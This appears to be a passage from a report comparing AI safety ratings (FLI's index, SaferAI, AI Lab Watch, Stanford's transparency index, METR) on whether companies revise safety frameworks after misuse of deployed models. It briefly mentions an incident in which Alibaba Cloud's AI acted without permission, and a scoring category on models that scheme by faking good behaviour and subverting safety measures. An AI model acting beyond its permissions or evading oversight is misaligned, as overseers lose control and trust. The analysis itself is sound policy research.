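Major Safety Incidents & Response, which FLI added in 2026, is the part of the index that comes closest to testing whether a company uses evidence from deployed models to revise its safety framework, because reviewers assess what the company did after a real event. But the reviewers' published comments are mostly about harm to individual users. They mention lawsuits over deaths and self-harm involving OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta's record on child safety, and the reported generation of child sexual abuse material with Grok. These harms are serious, but they provide little evidence about a framework's thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

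The comments also focus more on the harm than on the response. Reviewers give Alibaba Cloud the clearest credit for a response, finding that it "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission. The Future of Life Institute also notes a lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, which, if true, is the opposite of what the loop requires.

The grading scale for Current Harms ranges from A, for no meaningful failures, to F, for widespread failures and uncontrolled harm. It has no level for a company that had a serious failure and corrected it well. The indicator also depends on public reports, so a company that looks hard for misuse and publishes its findings may give reviewers more incidents to count against it. FLI does praise OpenAI's misuse reports, but reviewers have no rule for weighing credit for such reports against the incidents they disclose.

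Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Others include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's summary of this domain concentrates on technical transparency, lobbying and the gap between what executives say and what companies do, and does not discuss incident reports. The institute does recommend that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Such notices would help outsiders, but a company could send them without changing its risk model.

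Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions covers how companies watch their own use of AI, so most of the evidence it captures does not come from customers. Companies hope to find dangerous behaviour by studying a model's inner workings, but one reviewer in this domain objects that "detection is not prevention". The objection also applies to learning from evidence after release, for example when a misuse team only bans accounts.

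### How the grades changed

The table gives each Summer 2026 grade, with the grade from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) in brackets.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | B- (C+) | C+ (C+) | C (C+) | C- (D+) | D (D+) |
| Current Harms | B- (C+) | C (C-) | C (C) | D- (D+) | F (F) |
| Information Sharing | B+ (A-) | B- (B) | B- (C) | D+ (D-) | D (C) |
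| Existential Safety | D+ (D) | D+ (D) | D (D) | F (F) | F (F) |
| Overall | C+ (C+) | C (C+) | C (C) | D+ (D) | F (D) |

The Current Harms domain is not fully comparable across the two editions because it had seven indicators in the winter and nine in the summer. The Safety Frameworks domain kept its four indicators, and no company moved more than one step there.

Even these small changes are hard to interpret. xAI's grade for its framework fell from D+ to D, but the framework dates from August 2025, before the winter edition, so changes to its text cannot explain the fall. Trager joined the panel after the winter edition, and the other reviewers may have become stricter or judged xAI against newer frameworks from its competitors.

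Google DeepMind's grade also fell one step, after it published a version of its framework that covers more risks and includes more detail on incidents. Reviewers criticised the framework for having no clear decision-maker and no audit, and one found that it effectively voided earlier commitments to pause. A company's grade can therefore fall while its text on post-deployment evidence improves.

Anthropic moved up a step even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers credited the company with detailed thresholds and threat modelling, a named officer, and outside reviews.

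Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. This matters for learning from deployment because a pause is the strongest response a company can make to evidence of serious risk. Several companies now also make their response depend partly on competitors. OpenAI, for instance, may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models, provided it acknowledges this publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than theirs, and does not increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under such a clause, a company could accept that a misuse case revealed a weakness and still argue that fixing it would make little difference because attackers could switch to another model.

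Overall grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fell from 2.31 in the winter to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. FLI's tables show the C, but one passage of its text incorrectly gives a C+.

### Why nobody can trace a grade to one indicator

Reviewers for FLI's Index choose their own weights, and FLI does not publish them, so readers can't calculate how much monitoring counts toward a company's score. If every reviewer weighted the four Safety Frameworks indicators equally, Risk Treatment would account for a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the overall score. The monitoring row is half of the evidence on Risk Treatment, so its share would be about 2%. SaferAI does publish its weights, and its three criteria most closely related to learning from evidence after release account for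 about 3% of a company's score.

FLI's published grade for a domain can hide a weakness that every reviewer found. Suppose two reviewers give a company the same scores on the four-point scale: 3.3 for identifying risks, 2.0 for analysing them, 1.0 for treating them and 2.7 for governance. The first reviewer counts Risk Treatment as 10% of the domain and each of the others as 30%, which gives 2.5, a C+. The second counts Risk Treatment as 55% and each of the others as 15%, which gives 1.75, a C-. FLI would average the two and publish a C, which doesn't show that both reviewers considered the company's risk treatment poor.

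Now suppose the company builds a good feedback loop, and both reviewers raise its mark for Risk Treatment from 1.0 to 3.0. The first reviewer's domain grade rises by 0.2 points and the second's by 1.1. The average of the two grades rises by 0.65, which raises the overall score by about 0.1. A better whistleblowing policy could raise the overall score by a similar amount.

Real reviewers give less detail than this example suggests. They only have to give one grade per company and domain, not marks for individual indicators, and comments are optional. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only selected comments, without naming who wrote them.

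An advantage of this method is that an expert who thinks a framework is worth little unless it responds to evidence can mark the whole domain down. Under fixed weights, a company can lose the same small amount for a missing feedback loop however much the omission matters. FLI would make the experts' judgements far more useful if it published their weights, or their grades for each indicator, even anonymously.

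### Does FLI use SaferAI's scores?

SaferAI groups its 65 criteria into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. FLI took its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, so they have the same names as these dimensions. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings, and FLI drew on that evidence for the grading sheets. But FLI states that its own reviewers did all the scoring.

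The sheets support that statement. The rows on identifying, analysing and treating risk contain summaries of company documents with page references, but none of SaferAI's percentages. The table of contents for this domain starts with an entry called "Overall Scores", but no scores appear before the first indicator. FLI therefore seems to use SaferAI's structure and material, but not its scores. Reviewers could still have looked up SaferAI's public ratings.

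Because of this overlap, agreement between the two raters is weaker confirmation than if they had gathered their evidence separately. FLI also lost some detail when it adapted SaferAI's structure. Its sheet has only two rows under Risk Treatment, one for safeguards and one for continuous monitoring. SaferAI's two criteria on new risks have no rows of their own, so FLI's reviewers would have had to piece together evidence on them from other rows.

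## What do AI Lab Watch and other assessments add?

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), does not fill the gap that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves. It has categories for preventing misuse and for sharing information about incidents, but none of its seven category descriptions mentions revising a risk assessment based on how people use a model. Other assessments help more with single steps of the loop. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what companies disclose about use and misuse. METR's comparison of frameworks helps readers identify which companies have a threshold that a finding could change.

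### What AI Lab Watch scores

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unfunded, unincorporated and "just me". He lists actions that AI companies can take to improve safety, collects public information on what they do, and scores them. He worries mainly about future AI causing an existential catastrophe. The scores below are from July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
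|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
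| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Under misuse prevention, Stein-Perlman wants companies to be ready to stop catastrophic misuse once their models can enable it. This applies to models offered through an API, which lets customers use a model that runs on the company's servers. Anthropic scores highest, at 12%, which adds only about 1.4 points to its total. Because the category rewards preparation for a future danger, a company that had found a hundred smaller misuse cases and corrected its risk model after each one would not clearly earn more than a company with a good plan.

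The category description that comes closest to covering monitoring is the one on scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. Under that description, companies that can't reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some of the models that do it, especially when they use those models internally. Such monitoring targets models rather than customers, so it probably would not help a developer notice the extortion group in the invented case.

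The risk information sharing category covers incidents, but Stein-Perlman groups them with risks and capabilities, so a company could score well by publishing test results without disclosing any misuse cases. This category accounts for about 2.2 of xAI's 3 points.

Evidence from use would fit best under risk assessment, which has the largest weight. Stein-Perlman wants companies to find out whether their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are, through evaluations and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Twelve reconstructed break-ins would also help answer that question, in some ways better than a benchmark score would, but the description does not mention real misuse.

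### How the scorecard changed

The first version, launched on 30 April 2024, gave Anthropic a much higher score. Stein-Perlman had sent several companies questions about their safety practices, including whether they check customers' identities and how they prevent jailbreaks. He received almost no answers within a week, though he wrote that he had not pressed for them. *Questions for labs* reports that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections and clarified a couple of policies, and that Stein-Perlman raised the company's score from 45 to 48. The score may have risen only because he had learned more about Anthropic's existing practices.

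According to the post list of Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch*, he redid the content from scratch for a new version, which he announced on his blog on 26 May 2025. Anthropic's fall from 48% to 27% by July 2025 therefore does not mean that it became less safe. Scores also moved slightly within the new version. SaferAI's paper quotes 20% for Google DeepMind, one point below the July figure.

One "deployment" criterion in the first version came closer to the loop's fourth step than any category description in the second. A company could earn credit for keeping its most powerful models behind an API or, failing that, for naming a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. The latter option tied a finding to a deployment decision, although the finding would usually come from tests before release.

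The same category gave companies credit for enforcing usage rules and checking customers' identities. A reader objected that companies can't consistently impose such measures on open models, and that for current, low-risk models the drawbacks of the measures outweigh the benefits. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. The 2025 description of misuse prevention largely avoids the second objection, because it only requires companies to prepare for more dangerous models. But companies can only learn from present models, so the change also makes the category less useful for judging whether they do learn.

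In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" but considers them much better than nothing. He mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information. A discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* shows one reason for his doubts. He shared a reader's impression that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic, but found it hard to capture this with objective criteria and public information. It is hard for the same reason to score whether a developer's safety framework learns from evidence after release.

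It is uncertain whether Stein-Perlman still maintains the site. At launch, he wrote that he would decide based on feedback whether to keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it. The July 2025 scores predate version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3 of Anthropic's, so they are little help in judging what either company promises now.

### What companies disclose about use and misuse

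The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, how they build them and how people use them. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and about a dozen have some bearing on evidence gathered after release. The closest ones cover:

- whether the company discloses misuse incidents and major security incidents involving the model;
- how, and how often, it enforces its usage policy;
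- whether users can submit feedback, and whether the company summarises what they report;
- whether outsiders can report flaws, earn rewards for finding them, and know when they might face legal action;
- how much people use the model, where, and for what.

These disclosures would help outsiders check a risk model. If the developer in the extortion case published how many accounts it banned each year for attempted break-ins, readers could compare that number with its assumption of 200 criminal groups. The bans would cover only the attempts the company caught, and one group may hold many accounts, but a count in the thousands would still give readers reason to doubt the assumption.

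*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Among the companies that also have safety frameworks, Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

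The fall is partly because the test got harder. Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators for this edition and added new ones on usage data and monitoring. In 2024 every company they scored submitted a report on its own practices, but in 2025 they had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. They acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process.

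Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) adds that many of these areas have stayed opaque for three years, and its *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the problem as industry-wide. This hinders anyone who wants to check risk models from outside, since they would first need figures on use.

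The nine US companies score higher on average than the four others, although the two lowest scorers are American. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, attributes the gap to disclosures about usage data, impact after release and accountability.

Wan and colleagues also compare Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosures earn some points that OpenAI's don't, and miss only two that OpenAI's earn, on rewards for finding flaws and on the policy for keeping and deleting data. Anthropic therefore scores at least as well as OpenAI on disclosing misuse incidents and on enforcement, even though the Future of Life Institute singles out OpenAI's misuse reports for praise. Each indicator is worth a single point, so the scores don't reflect how detailed or regular such reports are. The indicator on rewards requires a public programme, so a private one earns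 nothing, however much the company learns from it.

A high score on this index is weak evidence that a company has a feedback loop. None of the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, is among the twelve whose frameworks METR compares. One indicator covers whether a company discloses its risk thresholds and another covers whether it publishes a log of changes to its model, but none covers whether an incident led to a new threshold. The developer in the extortion case could earn every relevant point without changing the "one in twenty" in its risk model.

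### Reports on impact and risk management

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has studied the same kind of disclosure. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* sets out four practices, with input from more than 30 stakeholders, and collects over 70 examples. One is to share information on use, such as the sectors and countries where people use a model and the applications others build on it. Another is to support research on a model's effects on society, for instance on jobs.

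In 2026 the organisation measured the progress of 13 providers. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They looked at whether providers report incidents and policy violations, the practice closest to catastrophic misuse. Measuring progress is useful because a provider that starts to publish misuse cases gives outsiders something to compare with its later risk assessments. But the practices cover only what providers document publicly, not what they do with a report internally.

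A UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026 comes closer to risk management itself. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, it compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. It found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and it called for stronger documentation and controls both in risk assessment and after deployment. This fits SaferAI's low scores, but eWeek's brief account does not establish whether the assessment tested any link between the two areas, which is what matters for the loop.

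### What unscored comparisons contribute

METR identifies nine common elements of safety frameworks, counts how many frameworks contain each, and quotes the relevant clauses side by side, but it doesn't score companies. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often to evaluate models, and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans.

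METR counts only whether an element is present, so a clause saying a company "may" update its framework counts the same as one that sets a deadline. All twelve companies can therefore have a provision for updates even though SaferAI scores most of them poorly on feeding new risks back.

The comparison is more useful for identifying where a misuse case could have an effect. METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so at those companies a finding could change a safeguard but not a threshold. METR also lists the dangers each framework covers, and only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's include manipulation or persuasion. Google DeepMind therefore seems to be the only one of the twelve where evidence of an influence operation could lead to a revised threshold.

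The quoted clauses also describe how companies set their thresholds. OpenAI bases its thresholds on a threat model for each category of risk. Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. Evidence from the use of a released model could inform either method, but none of the nine threshold clauses METR quotes mentions it. A company might still cover such evidence elsewhere in its framework, as Meta does.

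METR also defines halting conditions by capabilities, as commitments by companies to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. The definition does not mention misuse of a released model, although such misuse may be the first sign that a company underestimated a capability. METR's comparison covers older versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

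*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes a method for grading frameworks from A to F but does not grade any company. Its seven criteria are credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny, and 21 indicators make these more specific. The paper suggests that graders use surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds.

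The rubric helpfully separates whether a framework would keep risk acceptable from whether the company would follow it. In the extortion case, the company had released the model on the assumption of one in twenty, so the investigators' figure of one in four would undermine the framework's credibility. The company could still earn a good grade for compliance if it had followed every procedure. A grader who considered the case would mark the framework down for its error, but the grade would not measure whether the company had learned from it.

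### Which steps each assessment covers

Few assessments cover whether a finding reaches the right person. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the July 2025 edition of its index, includes detailed scores on this. Anthropic and xAI scored 75% for incident escalation procedures, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. For naming an owner for every key risk, xAI again scored 75%, but Anthropic scored only 25%. A company can have a good procedure for alerting its executives to an emergency without making clear who should revise the risk model afterwards.

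The table lists the part of each assessment that comes closest to each step. "None" means that no criterion, category or indicator specifically addresses that step. An entry means only that the assessment covers something relevant, which may be a promise, a plan or a disclosure. SaferAI's entry under "Change" is the most direct, but it applies only to newly identified risks.

| Assessment | Detect | Analyse | Pass on | Change | Record and disclose |
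|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Monitoring safeguards; finding new risks | None | Risk owners; escalation procedures | New risk modelling when a new risk appears | Information sharing |
| Future of Life Institute | Monitoring of risks and safeguards | None | Risk governance | Response to major incidents | Incident reporting |
| AI Lab Watch | Preparation for misuse and scheming | None | None | None | Sharing information on incidents |
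| Foundation Model Transparency Index | User feedback; reports of flaws | None | None | None | Misuse and security incidents; usage data |
| Partnership on AI | Usage information | Research on effects on society | None | None | Incidents and policy violations |
| UC Berkeley | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Documentation |
| METR | Timing of evaluations | None | Accountability | Provision for updates | None |
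| Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung | None | None | None | Credibility and robustness, indirectly | Transparency |

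## Why do the raters disagree, and what can public documents not show?

SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, at 21% and 20%, but two other raters score Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, in the version that Stelling and colleagues cite, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

The table covers the five companies that all three groups rate. The places in brackets are among these five only.

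| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FLI overall, Summer 2026 | FLI, Safety Frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | C+ (1st) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | C (2nd) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | C (3rd) | C |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | D+ (4th) | C- |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | F (5th) | D |

All three raters put Anthropic first and xAI last, but they differ on the companies in between. Their percentages are not comparable. SaferAI defines each step of its scale in words, whereas Stein-Perlman calls his weights and criterion scores "largely judgment calls". He writes on AI Lab Watch that he endorses the words more than the numbers. In the comments under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers in a reply to someone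 else, saying they convey a lot of real information that a more cautious design would lose.

### Weights explain little of the gap

Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters assessing the same topic differently (measurement), 38% to their covering different topics (scope), and only 6% to their giving topics different importance (weight).

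Weighting also seems to matter least for Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Meta one point ahead overall. Meta leads by 1 point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 4 on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 on treating risks. If SaferAI weighted risk treatment at 40% and the other dimensions at 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 0.6 points. Even if SaferAI counted only risk treatment, Google DeepMind would lead by 7 points, less than half of its 15-point lead in AI Lab Watch's scores.

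Google DeepMind also scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of FLI's domains, so no reweighting of those categories or domains would put Meta ahead. The weights FLI's reviewers choose within each domain may matter too, but outsiders cannot calculate how much.

### Frameworks alone, or everything public

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents, including model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the assessment to frameworks. First, a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may record only what a company did once. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but if its current framework omits the practice, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, larger companies publish more, which could bias the comparison in their favour. Third,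 model cards vary in detail, even between models from the same company.

This choice excludes most of what puts Google DeepMind ahead in AI Lab Watch's ratings. In the July 2025 figures, about 11.5 points of the 16-point gap between the two companies come from testing models for dangerous capabilities and supporting safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for published research, and none for tests that a company ran but did not commit to in its framework.

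FLI's domains show the same pattern. Google DeepMind is three steps ahead of Meta on Risk Assessment, where reviewers grade the tests a company has carried out, and four steps ahead on Current Harms, which covers safety outcomes. It is only one step ahead on Safety Frameworks, the domain closest to SaferAI's subject.

Little of this concerns what either company learns from misuse. Misuse prevention contributes half a point to Google DeepMind's lead in AI Lab Watch. In SaferAI's rating, Meta's better scores for finding new risks and feeding them back are also worth about half a point. The individual criteria are more useful than either total for judging which company has the better feedback loop.

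Scope affects Anthropic's scores too. SaferAI left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because it considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. At least in its March 2026 version, the framework covers evidence from deployed models, so Anthropic's 0% for finding new risks after release may reflect SaferAI's choice of document as well as Anthropic's practice.

### Different readings of the same commitments

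Raters can also disagree when they assess the same thing. In its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for their safety frameworks. The grades are three steps apart, even though FLI used SaferAI's own indicators in this domain and SaferAI scored the two companies almost equally. The raters may have looked at slightly different versions of the frameworks, but they probably also valued the same commitments differently. SaferAI marks down discretionary wording, which Google DeepMind uses often, while an FLI reviewer can overlook it if the rest of the framework seems sound.

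SaferAI's own judgement may also have shifted. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet from the July 2025 edition of the index, lists percentages under SaferAI's criterion headings. Meta's scores there are 69% for risk modelling and 33% for risk identification as a whole, compared with 41% and 23% in SaferAI's later paper. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the assessment, so a revised Meta framework probably doesn't explain the drop. SaferAI may have rescored Meta or adjusted the criteria. A ten-point fall in one dimension lowers the overall score by 2.5 points, more than twice Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, so the order of these two companies in SaferAI's ranking means very little.

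xAI's score for risk identification went the other way, from 5% to 22%, but xAI had published a new framework in August 2025.

Berg and colleagues found another source of error in ESG ratings, which they call a rater effect, where a rater's overall view of a company influences how it scores the company on specific topics. FLI's ratings could have the same problem because each reviewer gives one grade for a whole domain. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in all six domains may reflect real differences, reviewers' general impressions, or both. SaferAI limits the problem by giving a quotation and a reason for each score, which readers can check. Still, one researcher did the first scoring for three of the four dimensions at all twelve companies, so an impression formed on one criterion could influence the next score.

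### When raters agree

These raters share evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's material on frameworks. In its Existential Safety domain, it also uses AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research, adding newer papers and companies that AI Lab Watch did not cover. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the fact that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework.

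Suppose SaferAI overlooks a clause about misuse reports in a company's framework and leaves it out of the evidence it passes to FLI. SaferAI would give the company a low score and FLI's reviewers might well do the same, but their agreement would come from a single oversight. Even without such sharing, all the raters read the same published frameworks, so if a company leaves its feedback loop out of its framework, every rater who relies on that text will miss it.

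Agreement between raters is more convincing when one has evidence that the other lacks. FLI has some, such as survey answers, investigative journalism and benchmark results, but very little of it concerns what companies do with misuse findings.

### Limits the raters acknowledge

Stelling and colleagues list three limitations of their ratings, and each affects the scores for the loop:

- Documents may not match practice. Besides underrating companies that do more than they disclose, SaferAI may overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.
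- SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could promise outside audits and then choose auditors without the necessary expertise. It could also promise to review every misuse case and give the job to someone who never recommends a change.
- Scoring requires judgement. The line between partial coverage (25%) and moderate coverage (50%) is not always sharp, and reasonable people may place the same passage on either side of it.

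To reduce the third problem, two more researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency, and SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements. The second problem is harder to reduce because SaferAI would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards perform as intended.

Companies control most of what they disclose, so FLI chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their model weights, so FLI looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a sensible way to build an index, but it tends to leave out work that companies don't make public, which may be one reason why FLI has no indicator for the feedback loop.

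The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that:

- its Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and probably understates real harm;
- its focus on practices that leave a public record may undervalue safety culture;
- reviewers' backgrounds shape their grades, and letting them choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent.

Culture matters for learning from evidence after release because someone has to be willing to tell a colleague that the company's risk estimate is wrong. Readers can't tell from a framework whether employees feel free to do this, even if it names the person they should tell.

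FLI's survey could fill some of these gaps, because FLI can ask companies questions that no public document answers. FLI highlights survey answers in the grading sheets, so reviewers know which claims come from the company. In the 2026 survey, FLI also asks what financial, commercial and governance ties a company has to the outsiders who test its models, which helps reviewers decide how far to trust those tests. A company's account of its own misuse investigations involves no such third party, so if a company said it always updates its risk models after serious misuse, FLI would have to take its word for it.

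### Old ratings of new frameworks

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. If a company lowered a threshold in late June 2026 because of a misuse case, the change came after the 3 June cut-off, and reviewers could not consider it until the next edition.

AI Lab Watch is more out of date. According to a notice on a copy of the site, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025 but might return or hand it to someone else. FLI's report also dates the last update to September 2025. According to the same report, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in SaferAI's paper may no longer be its latest.

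A delay can hide improvements as well as retreats. It is a particular problem for judging the loop, because the test is how quickly a company responds to evidence. Two ratings a year apart may show that a framework changed, but not whether the change came two weeks or ten months after a misuse case. A reader needs the company's own dated log of changes to find that out.

### What a company's silence proves

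Many frameworks don't mention feeding misuse findings back into risk models. How strongly this omission suggests that a company has no such process depends on how many companies with a working one would publish something about it.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 companies have a working loop. Before reading anything, an outsider would put the chance that a given company has one at 50%. Of the 100 with a loop, 60 publish nothing about it and 40 explicitly promise it. Of the 100 without one, 95 publish nothing about a loop and 5 explicitly promise one.

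| What the framework contains | Companies with a loop | Companies without a loop | Chance that such a company has a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a loop | 60 | 95 | 60 ÷ 155 = 39% |
| An explicit promise | 40 | 5 | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% |
| An explicit promise, if 20 companies without a loop make one | 40 | 20 | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |

Silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 39%, because most companies in the example keep quiet whether they have a loop or not. If disclosure were normal and only 10 of the 100 companies with a loop kept quiet, silence would lower the estimate to about 10%. A rule requiring companies to describe their loop would therefore make silence much more informative, even if some companies didn't comply.

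A promise is stronger evidence, but it weakens quickly when companies make promises they don't mean. If 20 companies without a loop make the promise instead of 5, the chance that a company making it has a loop drops from 89% to 67%. Silence also becomes less informative, because only 80 companies without a loop would then be silent. The chance that a silent company has one would be 60 ÷ 140, or 43%.

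The starting estimate also matters. Someone who thinks only 20% of companies have a working loop would lower that estimate to 14% for a company that makes no explicit promise of one. For a company that does make the promise, the estimate would rise to 67% if 5% of companies without a loop also make it, but only to 33% if 20% do.

If two raters both give a company 0% for its loop because the framework they read doesn't describe one, their scores should count as one piece of evidence, unless one of them also used another source. In the same example, the estimate should therefore fall from 50% to 39%. Counting the scores separately would lower it to 29%.

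Stelling and colleagues interpret a low score, such as the 0% that six companies get for feeding new risks back, as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable judgement about the document, but the score is much weaker evidence that the company ignores what it learns.

### Why companies might write promises that score well

It is hard to know whether the share of promises that are empty is closer to 5% or 20%, because companies have reasons both to make empty promises and to avoid them.

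The ratings give companies one reason to make strong commitments. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may", and a company can change the verb without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They also found that a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. This may mean that those five could learn from the others, or that companies with less advanced models find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

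Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for ESG ratings, partly because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. By the same reasoning, disagreement between AI raters has some value. A company can revise its framework to satisfy SaferAI's 65 criteria, but the new wording won't improve its benchmark results or research record, which FLI and AI Lab Watch consider. Unfortunately, neither uses such evidence to test the feedback loop, so a well-written promise may be all a company needs to score well on it.

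California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each time they violate them. This makes empty promises riskier, but the fine is small for the largest developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

Fines may also make honest companies more cautious. Suppose that, in the invented example, the threat of fines cuts empty promises from 20 to 5, but also cuts genuine ones from 40 to 20. An explicit promise would become better evidence, because 80% of promises would be genuine instead of 67%. But a reader would learn almost nothing from silence, since 80 of the 175 silent companies, or 46%, would have a loop, compared with 50% of all companies. A company could also keep the promise in its framework but weaken it to "may", which protects it legally but loses it a few points in SaferAI's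 rating.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything they learn from misuse. One is that attackers also read these reports. If the company in the invented extortion case explained which pattern of requests led it to detect the group, the next group would avoid that pattern.

Users' privacy is another reason a developer might not publish the details of an investigation. Investigators may read users' conversations, and a detailed account of twelve break-ins could identify the victims, or customers who turned out to be innocent.

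Disclosure also carries legal risk. A company that publishes the new figure of one in four admits that its earlier estimate of one in twenty was wrong, and a victim's lawyer may quote the admission in court. Even a promise to review such cases creates a standard the company can fail to meet.

The raters accept some secrecy. AI Lab Watch, for example, wants companies to keep some capabilities research to themselves. SaferAI responds to the broader argument for secrecy by saying that it chose practices it thinks companies should document publicly. A company can describe such a practice without publishing what it found. Meta earned its 75% for feeding new risks back without having to disclose any cases, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed misuse incidents as an input to monitoring without revealing any.

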